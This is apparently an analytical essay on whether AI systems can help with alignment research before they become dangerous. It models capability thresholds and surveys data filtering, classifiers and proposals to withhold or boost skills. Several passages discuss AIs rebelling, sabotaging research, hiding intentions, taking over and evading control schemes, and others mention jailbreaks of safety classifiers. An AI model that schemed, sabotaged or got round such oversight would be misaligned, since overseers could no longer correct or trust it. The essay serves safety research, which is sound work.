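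The same lopsided systems are the worst possible case under the opposite pair of rules. If research needs both capabilities and either one is enough for danger, then with the original thresholds, every system with at least 0.7 on one capability and less than 0.5 on the other is dangerous and useless for research. These are exactly the profiles that made up the 0.30.

### Five capabilities

Adding capabilities makes the choice of rules matter much more. With n capabilities, a usefulness threshold u and a higher danger threshold d, the widest and narrowest regions have volumes of

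$$V_{\text{widest}} = 1 - u^n - (1-d)^n \qquad V_{\text{narrowest}} = (d-u)^n$$

The widest region leaves out only the systems that are below u on everything and the systems that are at or above d on everything. Both groups become rare as the list gets longer. The narrowest region requires every capability to be between the two thresholds, which also becomes rare. With five capabilities and the original thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the volumes are:

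| | Danger needs all five | Danger is additive | Any one is enough for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needs all five | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| Usefulness is additive | 0.498 | 0.438 | 0.008 |
| Any one is enough for research | 0.97 | 0.907 | 0.137 |

The largest region is now about 3,000 times the size of the smallest, up from about 16 times with two capabilities. Two people who agree on both thresholds and on the list of capabilities could still disagree about whether nearly every possible system is useful and manageable or almost none is.

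A region can be small either because few systems are useful or because most useful systems are dangerous. If both research and danger need all five capabilities, the region has a volume of only 0.029 but contains 92% of useful profiles. If usefulness is additive and any one capability is enough for danger, half of all profiles are useful, but fewer than 2% of those are manageable. For a developer who has a useful system and wants to know whether it is dangerous, the share of useful profiles that are manageable is more relevant than the region's volume.

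The volumes are useful only for comparing rules that apply to the same list of skills, because splitting one skill into several changes all the volumes without changing any AI system.

### When research and harm need different capabilities

So far we have assumed that research and harm draw on the same capabilities, which is unlikely to be true. Alignment research doesn't require virology, and a biological attack doesn't require good taste in machine learning experiments. Some skills, such as programming, are useful for both.

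Suppose that research needs judgement and programming, each at a level of at least 0.5. Harm involves programming and persuasion, and the danger threshold for each is 0.7. If harm needs both, the region has a volume of 0.205 out of 1, and a developer who keeps persuasion below 0.7 can let judgement and programming rise to their maximum. If either skill alone is enough for harm, the volume is 0.07, because programming has to stay between 0.5 and 0.7 and persuasion has to stay below 0.7.

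When danger follows the weakest-link rule, a capability that is necessary for harm but not for research is therefore very valuable to a developer, because keeping it low limits the danger without reducing research usefulness. Under the any-one rule, keeping it low is still necessary, but doing so doesn't reduce the danger from the other capabilities.

Now suppose programming becomes dangerous at 0.5, the level at which it becomes useful. If harm also needs persuasion, the region shrinks only slightly, from 0.205 to 0.175. If programming alone is enough for harm, the region disappears, because a system with programming below 0.5 can't do the research and one at 0.5 or above is dangerous, whatever its levels of judgement and persuasion.

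One shared capability can close the region like this only if research requires it. If good judgement could make up for poor programming, or if judgement were enough by itself, some systems with programming below 0.5 would still be useful. Better defences against the shared capability would also reopen the region by raising that capability's danger threshold.

Cybersecurity is the most worrying real candidate for a shared capability, since finding a flaw in a program is ordinary work for a good programmer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, describes a model that the company intentionally did not train on cyber tasks, but that still improved a lot at them because it became more capable in general. It was nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities as Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model at the time, but remained far behind at exploiting them.

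This suggests that finding vulnerabilities is a shared skill, while exploiting them is closer to a skill that only the attacker needs. If an attack requires both, a developer may be able to keep a model useful for programming without making it a capable attacker. The protection is weaker against human hackers, who can use the model only to find the flaws and then exploit them themselves. "Far behind Mythos 5" compares Opus 5 with another model, so we can't tell from it which side of a danger threshold Opus 5 is on. Anthropic still blocks requests to write exploits.

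### Holding down one capability or all of them

If an AI is dangerous only when it has every capability on a list, developers have to limit just one of them, and they can choose one that isn't needed for research. If any one capability is enough to make it dangerous, they have to limit all of them. If danger is additive, limiting any of them reduces it, and it makes sense to start with those that matter least for research.

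Suppose harm draws on five capabilities that research doesn't need, and each attempt to keep one below its danger threshold has an independent 90% chance of working. Under the weakest-link rule, danger needs all five, so holding one down is enough. A single attempt then gives a 90% chance of safety, and a second raises it to 99%. Under the any-one rule, any of the five is enough for danger, so all five attempts have to work. The chance of that is only 59%, and each capability added to the list would lower it further.

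The same contrast applies to defences. When research needs two capabilities and danger also needs both, a perfect defence against one of them widens the region from 0.16 to 0.25, and every useful system becomes manageable. If either capability is enough for danger, the same defence widens the region from 0.04 to 0.10, and the undefended capability still has to stay below 0.7.

Developers can try to limit a capability by changing what a model learns. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical content out of the training data token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) instead of throwing out whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. With the filter, their largest models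 would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach a given level of medical ability as they would without it.

The filter also worked better as models got larger, which is encouraging because frontier models are much larger than most that academics can train. The filtered models could still learn to respond appropriately to medical questions. But medicine has its own vocabulary, so it is probably easier to filter out than an ability like persuasion or planning, which people show in almost everything they write.

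Anyone who can retrain a filtered model might restore the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters and found that filtering held up well against up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens meant to undo it. Filtering is therefore a plausible safeguard even for models that anyone can download, although an attacker with a bigger budget could train for longer.

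Developers can also leave the model unchanged and restrict what users get from it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from June 2026, describes two products built on the same model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved users.

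Fable 5 is a sensible design if any one of these abilities could be enough to cause a catastrophe, because it restricts each of them separately. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block cyber requests outright, the model made no progress on tests of offensive hacking. The design also keeps most of the model's usefulness, since more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

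Those tests didn't include attempts to get around the classifiers. In separate testing, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short time. Anthropic also chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, including harmless ones, which disadvantaged biologists. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two current models again share an underlying model, and organisations doing beneficial cyber or biomedical work can apply to use Mythos.

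Filtering lowers a capability of the model itself, whereas classifiers limit what users can get out of the model without changing its capability profile. Classifiers can therefore keep a model manageable when the worry is misuse by customers, but they do little if someone steals the weights and runs the model without them. They also wouldn't necessarily stop a misaligned model from using its hacking skills on its own initiative inside the company.

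Holding down every capability is much closer to a general pause. If research and danger draw on the same capabilities and any one is enough for danger, developers have to keep every capability below the danger threshold, because exceeding it on just one takes the system out of the region. If research also needs all of the capabilities, each one has to reach the usefulness threshold too.

### Rogero, Greenblatt and Carlsmith on the map

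In October 2025 the writer Joe Rogero published *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* on the forum LessWrong. It responded to a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about AIs that outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital research. Rogero made two arguments against relying on such AIs, one about their capabilities and one about their goals.

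According to the argument about ability, this much competence, combined with AI's speed and number of copies, might be enough to take over the world. Even if the AIs were superhuman in only a few fields, AI research would be one of them, and he thinks that is the field that matters. On the map, AI research is a shared capability and the any-one rule applies to danger. The level that makes this capability useful already makes it dangerous, so the region is closed.

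The argument about motives is that an AI able to solve alignment would notice that its own goals differ from people's. Human instructions often conflict or are ambiguous, so a useful AI has to be good at reconciling competing aims, and it would presumably apply this skill to its own aims. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about the motives of AI systems. Rogero gave a probability of more than 90% that AIs this capable would question why they should help, but only about 60% that their research abilities would be enough for a takeover.

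These probabilities matter because only the argument about ability concerns the region. A system that wants to rebel but has no realistic way to succeed is still manageable by definition. It might refuse to work or sabotage its research, which would be a serious but separate problem. By Rogero's own numbers, there is a substantial chance that the systems in the thought experiment couldn't take over with these abilities alone.

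Greenblatt made a similar point in his replies. He expects people to get useful work from misaligned AIs while controlling what they can do, even if the AIs know they are misaligned. He conceded that AIs too weak to rebel couldn't fully automate safety research, because an AI that people trusted with all of it would almost automatically be in a position to take over. But he thinks these weaker AIs could still do a good deal of helpful work.

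Much of the disagreement is therefore about where to put the usefulness threshold. Suppose research needs both capabilities, either one is enough for danger, and the danger threshold is 0.7. If "useful" means solving alignment and requires 0.7, there is no region. If "useful" means substantial help, the region has an area of 0.04 when that requires 0.5, and 0.16 when 0.3 is enough. Rogero could be right about the first threshold and Greenblatt about the other two, even if they agree on the rules.

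However, Rogero also doubted that weaker systems could make meaningful progress on alignment. He thought that any sweet spot would be a small target that developers couldn't hit reliably with current tools, and that competition would push the leading companies past it. This description fits the small square well but would fit the L-shaped strips poorly, because there one capability can overshoot in the right direction without taking the system out of the region.

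Later events give some support to the view that weaker systems can help. In similar debates, some people expected AI to be dangerous before it even doubled the speed of research. By October 2026, METR had measured close to a doubling at Anthropic, and there had been no catastrophe, despite alarming incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. So a region seems to exist if the standard is modest usefulness in AI research as a whole. This is much weaker evidence about conceptual alignment research, and no evidence about AIs that could take over the whole job.

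For that last step, Greenblatt would hand the research to aligned systems, which people trust even though they could do great harm, so he doesn't rely on the region. He thinks AIs that are only just good enough for this may be much easier to align than wildly superhuman ones. Rogero replied that nobody can yet give an AI specific goals, whether it is weak or powerful, so the weaker system may be no easier to align.

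Greenblatt's hope also depends on how even the AIs' skills are. If one skill that research needs lags far behind the rest, the others may be wildly superhuman by the time that skill is good enough. He thinks this probably won't happen, especially if developers work on the lagging skill. When research follows the weakest-link rule, raising the weakest skill, rather than holding a capability down, can bring a system into the region before its strongest skills become dangerous.

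Greenblatt had raised the problem of unlucky profiles before. In a February 2024 LessWrong discussion, another commenter wrote that any AI smart enough to be truly dangerous was trivially smart enough to do people's "alignment homework". Greenblatt objected that an AI with an unlucky capability profile could become extremely dangerous before it became very useful. In the most extreme version, an AI is far better than any human at persuasion before it reaches human level at safety research.

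These lopsided profiles cover an area of 0.30. They are dangerous and useless when research needs both capabilities but either one is enough for danger. Greenblatt thought such profiles were possible but didn't expect them. He thought it very likely that by the time AIs posed an existential danger without serious countermeasures, they would also be capable of being very useful, although misalignment might make it hard to benefit from them. The other commenter withdrew the word "trivially" but still considered this overwhelmingly likely.

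Carlsmith makes much the same prediction in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He expects any AI that could cause a loss of control to be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts. He adds that rogue AIs would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves eventually. This gives the prediction little support, because they might not have to solve it until after a takeover. Greenblatt joked in 2024 that AIs might take over the world and then have to employ human researchers to do their alignment research.

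Even if the prediction is right, the region might not exist. If every dangerous system is useful, usefulness can't come later than danger, but the two could arrive together. Carlsmith infers that someone would probably have had capable alignment researchers for at least some period before a loss of control, but that period could be very short. In his essay on the sweet spot, he says he is unsure whether people will get to benefit from one, and especially for how long. He accepts in a footnote that the ability to disempower humanity might come before the ability to help, and he mentions the worry that people might not recognize the sweet spot when they are in it.

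How long a window lasts depends on the path AI development takes through the region, so a large region doesn't guarantee a long window. Suppose developers raise one capability from 0 to 1 and then the other, at a rate of 0.1 a month. With the original thresholds, the system is useful but manageable for 12 months if either capability is enough for research and danger needs both. The window lasts four months if both rules are additive, and two months if both are weakest-link or both are any-one.

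If AI research speeds up fivefold, the 12 months become about ten weeks and the two months become 12 days. A slowdown that began inside the region would lengthen all these windows. But if research needs both capabilities and either is enough for danger, this system never enters the region, because its first capability passes 0.7 before the second rises above zero. Slowing down would only delay the danger. To enter the region, the developers would have to raise the second capability to 0.5 while the first was still below 0.7.

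## Whether one capability can stay weak while the others grow

Developers usually can't raise one capability to its maximum while another stays at zero, because bigger models and better training tend to improve most skills at the same time. The more closely skills rise together, the less it matters which pair of rules is right.

### A mixture of even and uneven systems

If two capabilities always have the same level, systems are useful but manageable between the usefulness threshold of 0.5 and the danger threshold of 0.7 under all nine pairs of rules. If all levels from 0 to 1 are equally common, a fifth of systems fall in this range.

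Real systems presumably lie somewhere between this case and full independence. Suppose that 80% of systems are perfectly even and the other 20% have two independent levels, as in the earlier table of areas. The even systems contribute 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the region under any rules, and the others contribute a fifth of the area in that table. The widest region shrinks from 0.66 to 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.29, and the narrowest grows from 0.04 to 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.17.

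| Pair of rules | All independent | 80% even | All even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest, two capabilities | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Both additive, two capabilities | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Narrowest, two capabilities | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Widest, five capabilities | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Narrowest, five capabilities | 0.0003 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

With five independent capabilities, the widest region was about 3,000 times as large as the narrowest. In the mixture, it is only about twice as large, so people who disagree about the rules would still make fairly similar predictions about most systems.

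Correlation makes both the best and the worst cases rarer. If systems become dangerous at 0.5 and useful only at 0.7, the only large group that is useful without being dangerous consists of specialists, which are strong at one thing and weak at the other. Their share falls from 0.30 to 0.06 in the mixture, because every even system becomes dangerous before it becomes useful. With the original thresholds, the share of systems that could be dangerous and useless for research also falls from 0.30 to 0.06.

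The two capabilities in the mixture have a correlation of 0.8. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the rules give the same result, because two capabilities can rise together while one stays behind. Suppose the second capability is always at 70% of the first, which is a perfect correlation. If either capability is enough for research and danger requires both, a system becomes useful when the first reaches 0.5 and stays manageable until the first reaches 1. If research requires both and either is enough for danger, a system isn't useful until the first capability reaches 0.71, when the second reaches 0.5. The first is already past the danger threshold by then, so no system is both useful and manageable.

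A developer therefore needs to know both whether capabilities rise together and whether they reach their thresholds at about the same time.

### How closely test scores move together

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain many different test scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied a closely related method to the benchmark scores of dozens of publicly available language models. A single component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97%.

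This is weaker evidence that capabilities rise together than it sounds, because the models differed enormously in size and training. Across such a wide range, almost any two skills look related. Shoe size predicts vocabulary well among children aged four to fourteen, because both grow with age, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds. The tests also covered things like general knowledge, school mathematics and short programs, so they provide little evidence about persuasion or research judgement.

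The research organisation Epoch AI repeated the exercise on newer models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and again found one dominant dimension. The second separated Anthropic's Claude models from many others, because the Claude models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. A company's training choices can apparently have a lasting effect on its models' relative strengths and weaknesses, even when general capability explains most of the differences between models.

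More recent results allow a direct comparison of two skills. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. Across the 18 models, the correlation on this score between vision and the category that covers mathematics and symbol manipulation is 0.87. Among the nine best models it is 0.73, which fits the point about shoe sizes.

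Yet all 18 models were more reliable at mathematics than at vision, by 8 to 45 percentage points. This resembles the example in which the second capability rises with the first but stays behind it. Human volunteers, by contrast, did best at vision (84% correct) and worst at mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%) on the pool of candidate questions.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. That figure makes vision look somewhat worse than it is, because 58% of the questions included an image. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so the exam was bound to concentrate on models' weak spots. But this selection can't easily explain why people and models found different categories hard.

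Vision seems to lag partly because longer reasoning does little to improve it. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability score fell by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. Improving a model mainly by giving it more time to reason will therefore widen the gap between the two skills.

The gap can also close quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 74% on vision, and by late November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%. Anthropic's score doubled from 31% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% with Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are wide, but a safety case that relied on weak vision would have needed rewriting within months.

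"Vision" is a broad label. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 86% of questions about whether objects were near one another, or how many were, while people correctly answered 71%. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, the generation of models that miscounts objects in a photograph seems to judge distances better than people do. Dividing capabilities more finely makes it easier to find one that lags, but harder to know whether a particular harm or research project depends on it.

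The ability to judge arguments may determine how much AI helps with alignment, while vision and arithmetic probably will not. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that combines three sets of questions into a score from 0 to 100. The largest set, with 60% of the weight, measures this ability with 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. A model rates each argument and is scored on how closely its ratings match those of experts. The other two sets test whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, and whether it can reason about unusual decisions, such as ones that involve copies of itself.

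The score of the companies' most capable models has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, so conceptual reasoning has kept improving along with other capabilities. However, the score is only loosely connected to performance elsewhere. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.6, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better on many other tests. Google's strongest general model at the time wasn't its best on the index either.

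Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because expert ratings are noisy. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments, and others gave second opinions on some, so a model with sound but different judgement could lose points. The index also has no threshold for danger or usefulness. It shows that conceptual reasoning is improving, but we can't tell from it whether conceptual reasoning will be good enough before some other skill becomes dangerous.

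### Putting a number on jaggedness

Researchers who want to track whether profiles are becoming more even need a measure of unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one based on the spread of human scores. If a model scores x on task i, and people have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, its level relative to people is

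$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They cap this number at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped levels across N tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

A model that is equally far above people at everything gets an index of zero, as does one that is equally far below them.

Their worked example uses one mathematics competition and one set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, so its index was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, so its index was 0.91. On these two tasks, Google's models improved and their performance became more even.

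Part of that change comes from the tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 in the mathematics competition, so that score had almost no room to rise, while its puzzle score had plenty of room to catch up. Any two tests with a maximum score will make a model's abilities look more even as it approaches full marks on both. Even a model with perfect results on both tests would have an index of 0.47 rather than zero, because it would be 2.50 standard deviations above people on one and 1.57 on the other. Morris and colleagues offer the example to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to establish a trend.

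The index treats peaks and gaps alike, which is a bigger limitation for anyone worried about danger. A model that matches the average person on four skills and is three standard deviations above average on a fifth, such as hacking, has an index of 1.2. A model that is three standard deviations *below* average on the fifth skill has the same index. If one strong skill is enough for a catastrophe, only the first model is worrying. The cap also hides how strong a peak is, because a skill ten standard deviations above the human average counts as three.

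Morris and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile as well, and they pay particular attention to its lowest points. They lean towards the hopeful view that a highly jagged system is less likely to escape human control than an even one, so they treat a rise in the low points as an early warning. But they caution that unexpected peaks could cause great disruption while the low points are still low.

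They acknowledge that jaggedness could be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at. Bostrom's system turns one superpower into several in the same way.

### Which skills are likely to lag

Toner expects profiles to stay uneven for some time, for four reasons. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Some jobs depend on information that is hard to put into a model's input, such as which colleague to call when a form doesn't work. Some settings contain opponents who try to trick the model. And physical work is harder to automate than work on a screen. She thinks AI may well overtake people at most things in the long run, so her claim is about the order and timing of improvements.

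If danger requires every link in a chain of capabilities, three of Toner's four reasons should hold back a takeover more than they hold back research. An AI system that tries to take power would have opponents, would have to deal with institutions that run on unwritten knowledge, and would at some point need things done in the physical world. Alignment research at a company happens mostly in code and text, among colleagues who want the model to succeed. Toner uses a codebase as the ideal case of information that fits into a model's input, and a scientific team as an example of a fully cooperative setting.

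Capabilities may grow unevenly because some are easier to check than others. Hacking is easy to practise because a program either breaks in or doesn't, but nobody can automatically mark a theory of how AI systems might go wrong. A model trained mostly on tasks with clear answers could therefore become a superb hacker long before it had good judgement about alignment. This mix of skills does the most harm when research needs both and one dangerous skill is enough for a catastrophe.

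Unplanned unevenness can therefore help or hurt, depending on which skills fall behind. Several researchers have proposed deliberately choosing which skill to keep weak.

### Proposals to leave something out

In an early proposal, *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that AI that doesn't model human beings could have safety advantages. Such a system would have trouble manipulating anyone and would be less able to learn what its evaluators wanted to see. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a related idea called STEM AI, which would learn only mathematics, science and engineering but could still design a better battery or prove a theorem.

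In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI hoped that a limited system might be enough for alignment research too. It reasoned that AI needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields to match people there, and that such "narrower" systems should be easier to align than general ones. But it also saw an advantage in the fact that language models already know a lot about human values from internet text, which is roughly the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out.

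*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes building an AI without agency rather than one without knowledge of a particular subject. One part of this system, called Scientist AI, would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. The system would have no goals of its own. People could use it to speed up research, including safety research, or to estimate whether an action proposed by another AI system would cause harm.

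All of these designs depend on a weakest-link rule for danger. If a takeover needs both knowledge and the ability to act on it, a system that only answers questions could not take over, however much it knows. This assumption is much more plausible for loss of control than for misuse, because a human attacker already has goals and can act on the answers. A simple program could also repeatedly query a Scientist AI for the action that would best achieve some aim and carry out each answer. The combination would behave like an agent, even though the Scientist AI alone would not.

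#### What a model can learn without the data

Developers have made the most progress with leaving a subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material related to biological weapons and then trained language models from scratch. The filter first searched each document for suspicious terms, then passed only the doubtful ones to a slower, trained classifier. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

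The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous material, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The retraining described earlier was also far less effective on them than on models whose developers had tried to suppress the same knowledge after training. That makes sense if suppression mostly hides knowledge that is still in the model, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning.

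The protection was much weaker when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might do. The filtered models could still use it because they had kept the general ability to read and reason about technical text on any subject. Filtering therefore removes what a model remembers but leaves most of its ability to use a document it is given. A developer can, to some extent, keep dangerous documents away from a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can do so for a model that anyone can download.

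Filtering training data also does little to limit skills such as persuasion, which a model can learn from almost any text. General progress can give a model skills that its developers did not deliberately train, as happened with Claude Opus 5's cyber skills.

#### Skills that research needs

The other difficulty is that the research may require the withheld skill. An alignment researcher who can't understand how people think can't predict whether a flawed argument will fool a reviewer, and can't notice when an AI is flattering its users. Someone who designs safeguards against a deceptive AI has to think about how it would get around them. A system without these abilities would be safer but would leave some of the hardest parts of the research to people.

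Giving up agency would also make a system less useful for research. The Claude agents did so well at weak-to-strong supervision because they could run their own experiments. A system that only answers questions could suggest experiments, but a person or another program would have to run them. A person would slow the work down, and a program that ran them automatically would restore much of the agency.

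Developers can still guard against misuse by withholding what alignment research clearly doesn't need, such as detailed knowledge of pathogens. It is much harder to name a skill that every path to an AI takeover requires but alignment research doesn't. Sustained secret planning is perhaps the best candidate, but developers don't know how to remove it from a system that is good at planning in general.

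### Speeding up what safety research lacks

Developers could push a useful skill forward instead of holding a dangerous one back. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, recommends this for the skills that safety work is most likely to lack, including researching messy conceptual problems, making good strategic decisions, and forming sound beliefs on questions where feedback is poor. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve programming, so Greenblatt and Stastny expect the conceptual skills to fall behind by default.

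One plan is to hand safety work over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker systems are easier to oversee, and its proponents think they are less likely to scheme. But while the last essential skill lags, a model's other abilities keep growing, including those that would help it hide its intentions. Developing the lagging skill sooner would allow a handover to a less dangerous system and give that system more time to work before other risks arrive.

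Redwood Research thinks an AI system can make up for some weaknesses with its strengths, so not every skill is a strict bottleneck. People can also fill in for a while, for instance by making strategic decisions until later models are better at them. Redwood would welcome some extreme strengths, such as vastly superhuman skill at mathematical proofs, which might speed up a formal approach to safety without adding much risk.

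The earlier example of two capabilities that rise together shows how a small increase in one could matter. Here the first is programming, which is enough for danger at 0.7, and the second is conceptual reasoning, which is always at 70% of programming. Research needs both at 0.5, so the system becomes dangerous before it becomes useful. If extra training adds 0.1 to conceptual reasoning at every stage, conceptual reasoning reaches 0.5 when programming is at about 0.57. If programming rises by 0.1 a month, the system is then useful but manageable for about 39 days.

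If the same training also adds 0.1 to programming, the window shrinks to about nine days, and the danger threshold arrives a month sooner. The benefit depends almost entirely on how little the training improves other skills.

Critics expect a lot of spillover because present AI systems are unreliable on tasks without a clear answer, and that weakness holds back AI research as well as alignment research. A technique that fixed it could speed up the whole field and leave less time for slower kinds of safety work, such as passing laws or building systems to verify what other countries are doing. One precedent is telling models to think step by step, which began as a simple way to get better answers and helped to inspire far more capable reasoning models.

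Supporters reply that training on one kind of task often generalises poorly. Practice at evaluating arguments in moral philosophy probably doesn't teach a model to design a better chip or a faster training method. They add that companies already spend so much on AI research skills that outsiders would contribute little. Claude Opus 5 scores higher than Anthropic's stronger general model on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which fits the idea that conceptual reasoning and general capability can separate to some degree, but doesn't show that anyone can separate them on purpose.

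The claim that companies would make the same advances anyway may not always hold. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects to using it as a general defence of work that improves AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued that training models on human feedback mattered less to progress than people thought, partly because others would have developed it regardless. The piece replies that competitors find every good idea only when enough informed people are looking, which is often not the case in machine learning.

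Supporters of work on conceptual reasoning think outside work could help because companies neglect the skill. If so, they can't also say that any harm from improving it would have happened anyway. That defence still works for spillover into programming or chip design, where companies are already trying hard, but not for dangerous skills that companies neglect, such as finding the flaws in a scheme for controlling AI. A model that reasons better about AI risk may well become better at finding those flaws too.

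A lack of trust may also hold AI back, even if it is capable. A model with excellent judgement is no help if people can't trust it to report its conclusions honestly, and better reasoning could make a dishonest model harder to catch. The argument for acceleration is therefore strongest while models are too weak to deceive their overseers and people check their work.

Even with these objections, accelerating a skill requires less than withholding one. A withheld skill has to stay below its threshold for as long as the system is in use, despite general progress, retraining and outside help, while an accelerated skill only has to arrive somewhat earlier than it otherwise would. Toner gives a related reason to start soon. If progress is jagged, safety research could be among the skills that lag unless someone works on it. If progress were even, people could wait for AI to become good at safety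 research along with everything else.

The two approaches can also be combined. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that an international project limit only the most dangerous AI capabilities while governments reward the most helpful ones. Governments could offer grants or prizes, promise to buy access to AI that reaches a certain standard on a benchmark, or build the systems themselves. This plan needs a reliable test for each capability, and the best available test for conceptual reasoning is only a few months old.

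Both approaches would fail if the missing skill that research needs is efficient learning. Top human experts can learn a great deal from very little data, and conceptual research may require the same ability because it offers so few clear examples. An AI system that learned as efficiently could do so from far more material than anyone can read in a lifetime. It might then quickly become superhuman at almost everything, and no other skill would stay weak for long. Redwood Research tentatively expects that AI can do the research without learning so efficiently, by compensating with more data and greater speed. Even if it can't, such learning might be so expensive to run that a system could use it for a few important problems but not for every skill at once.
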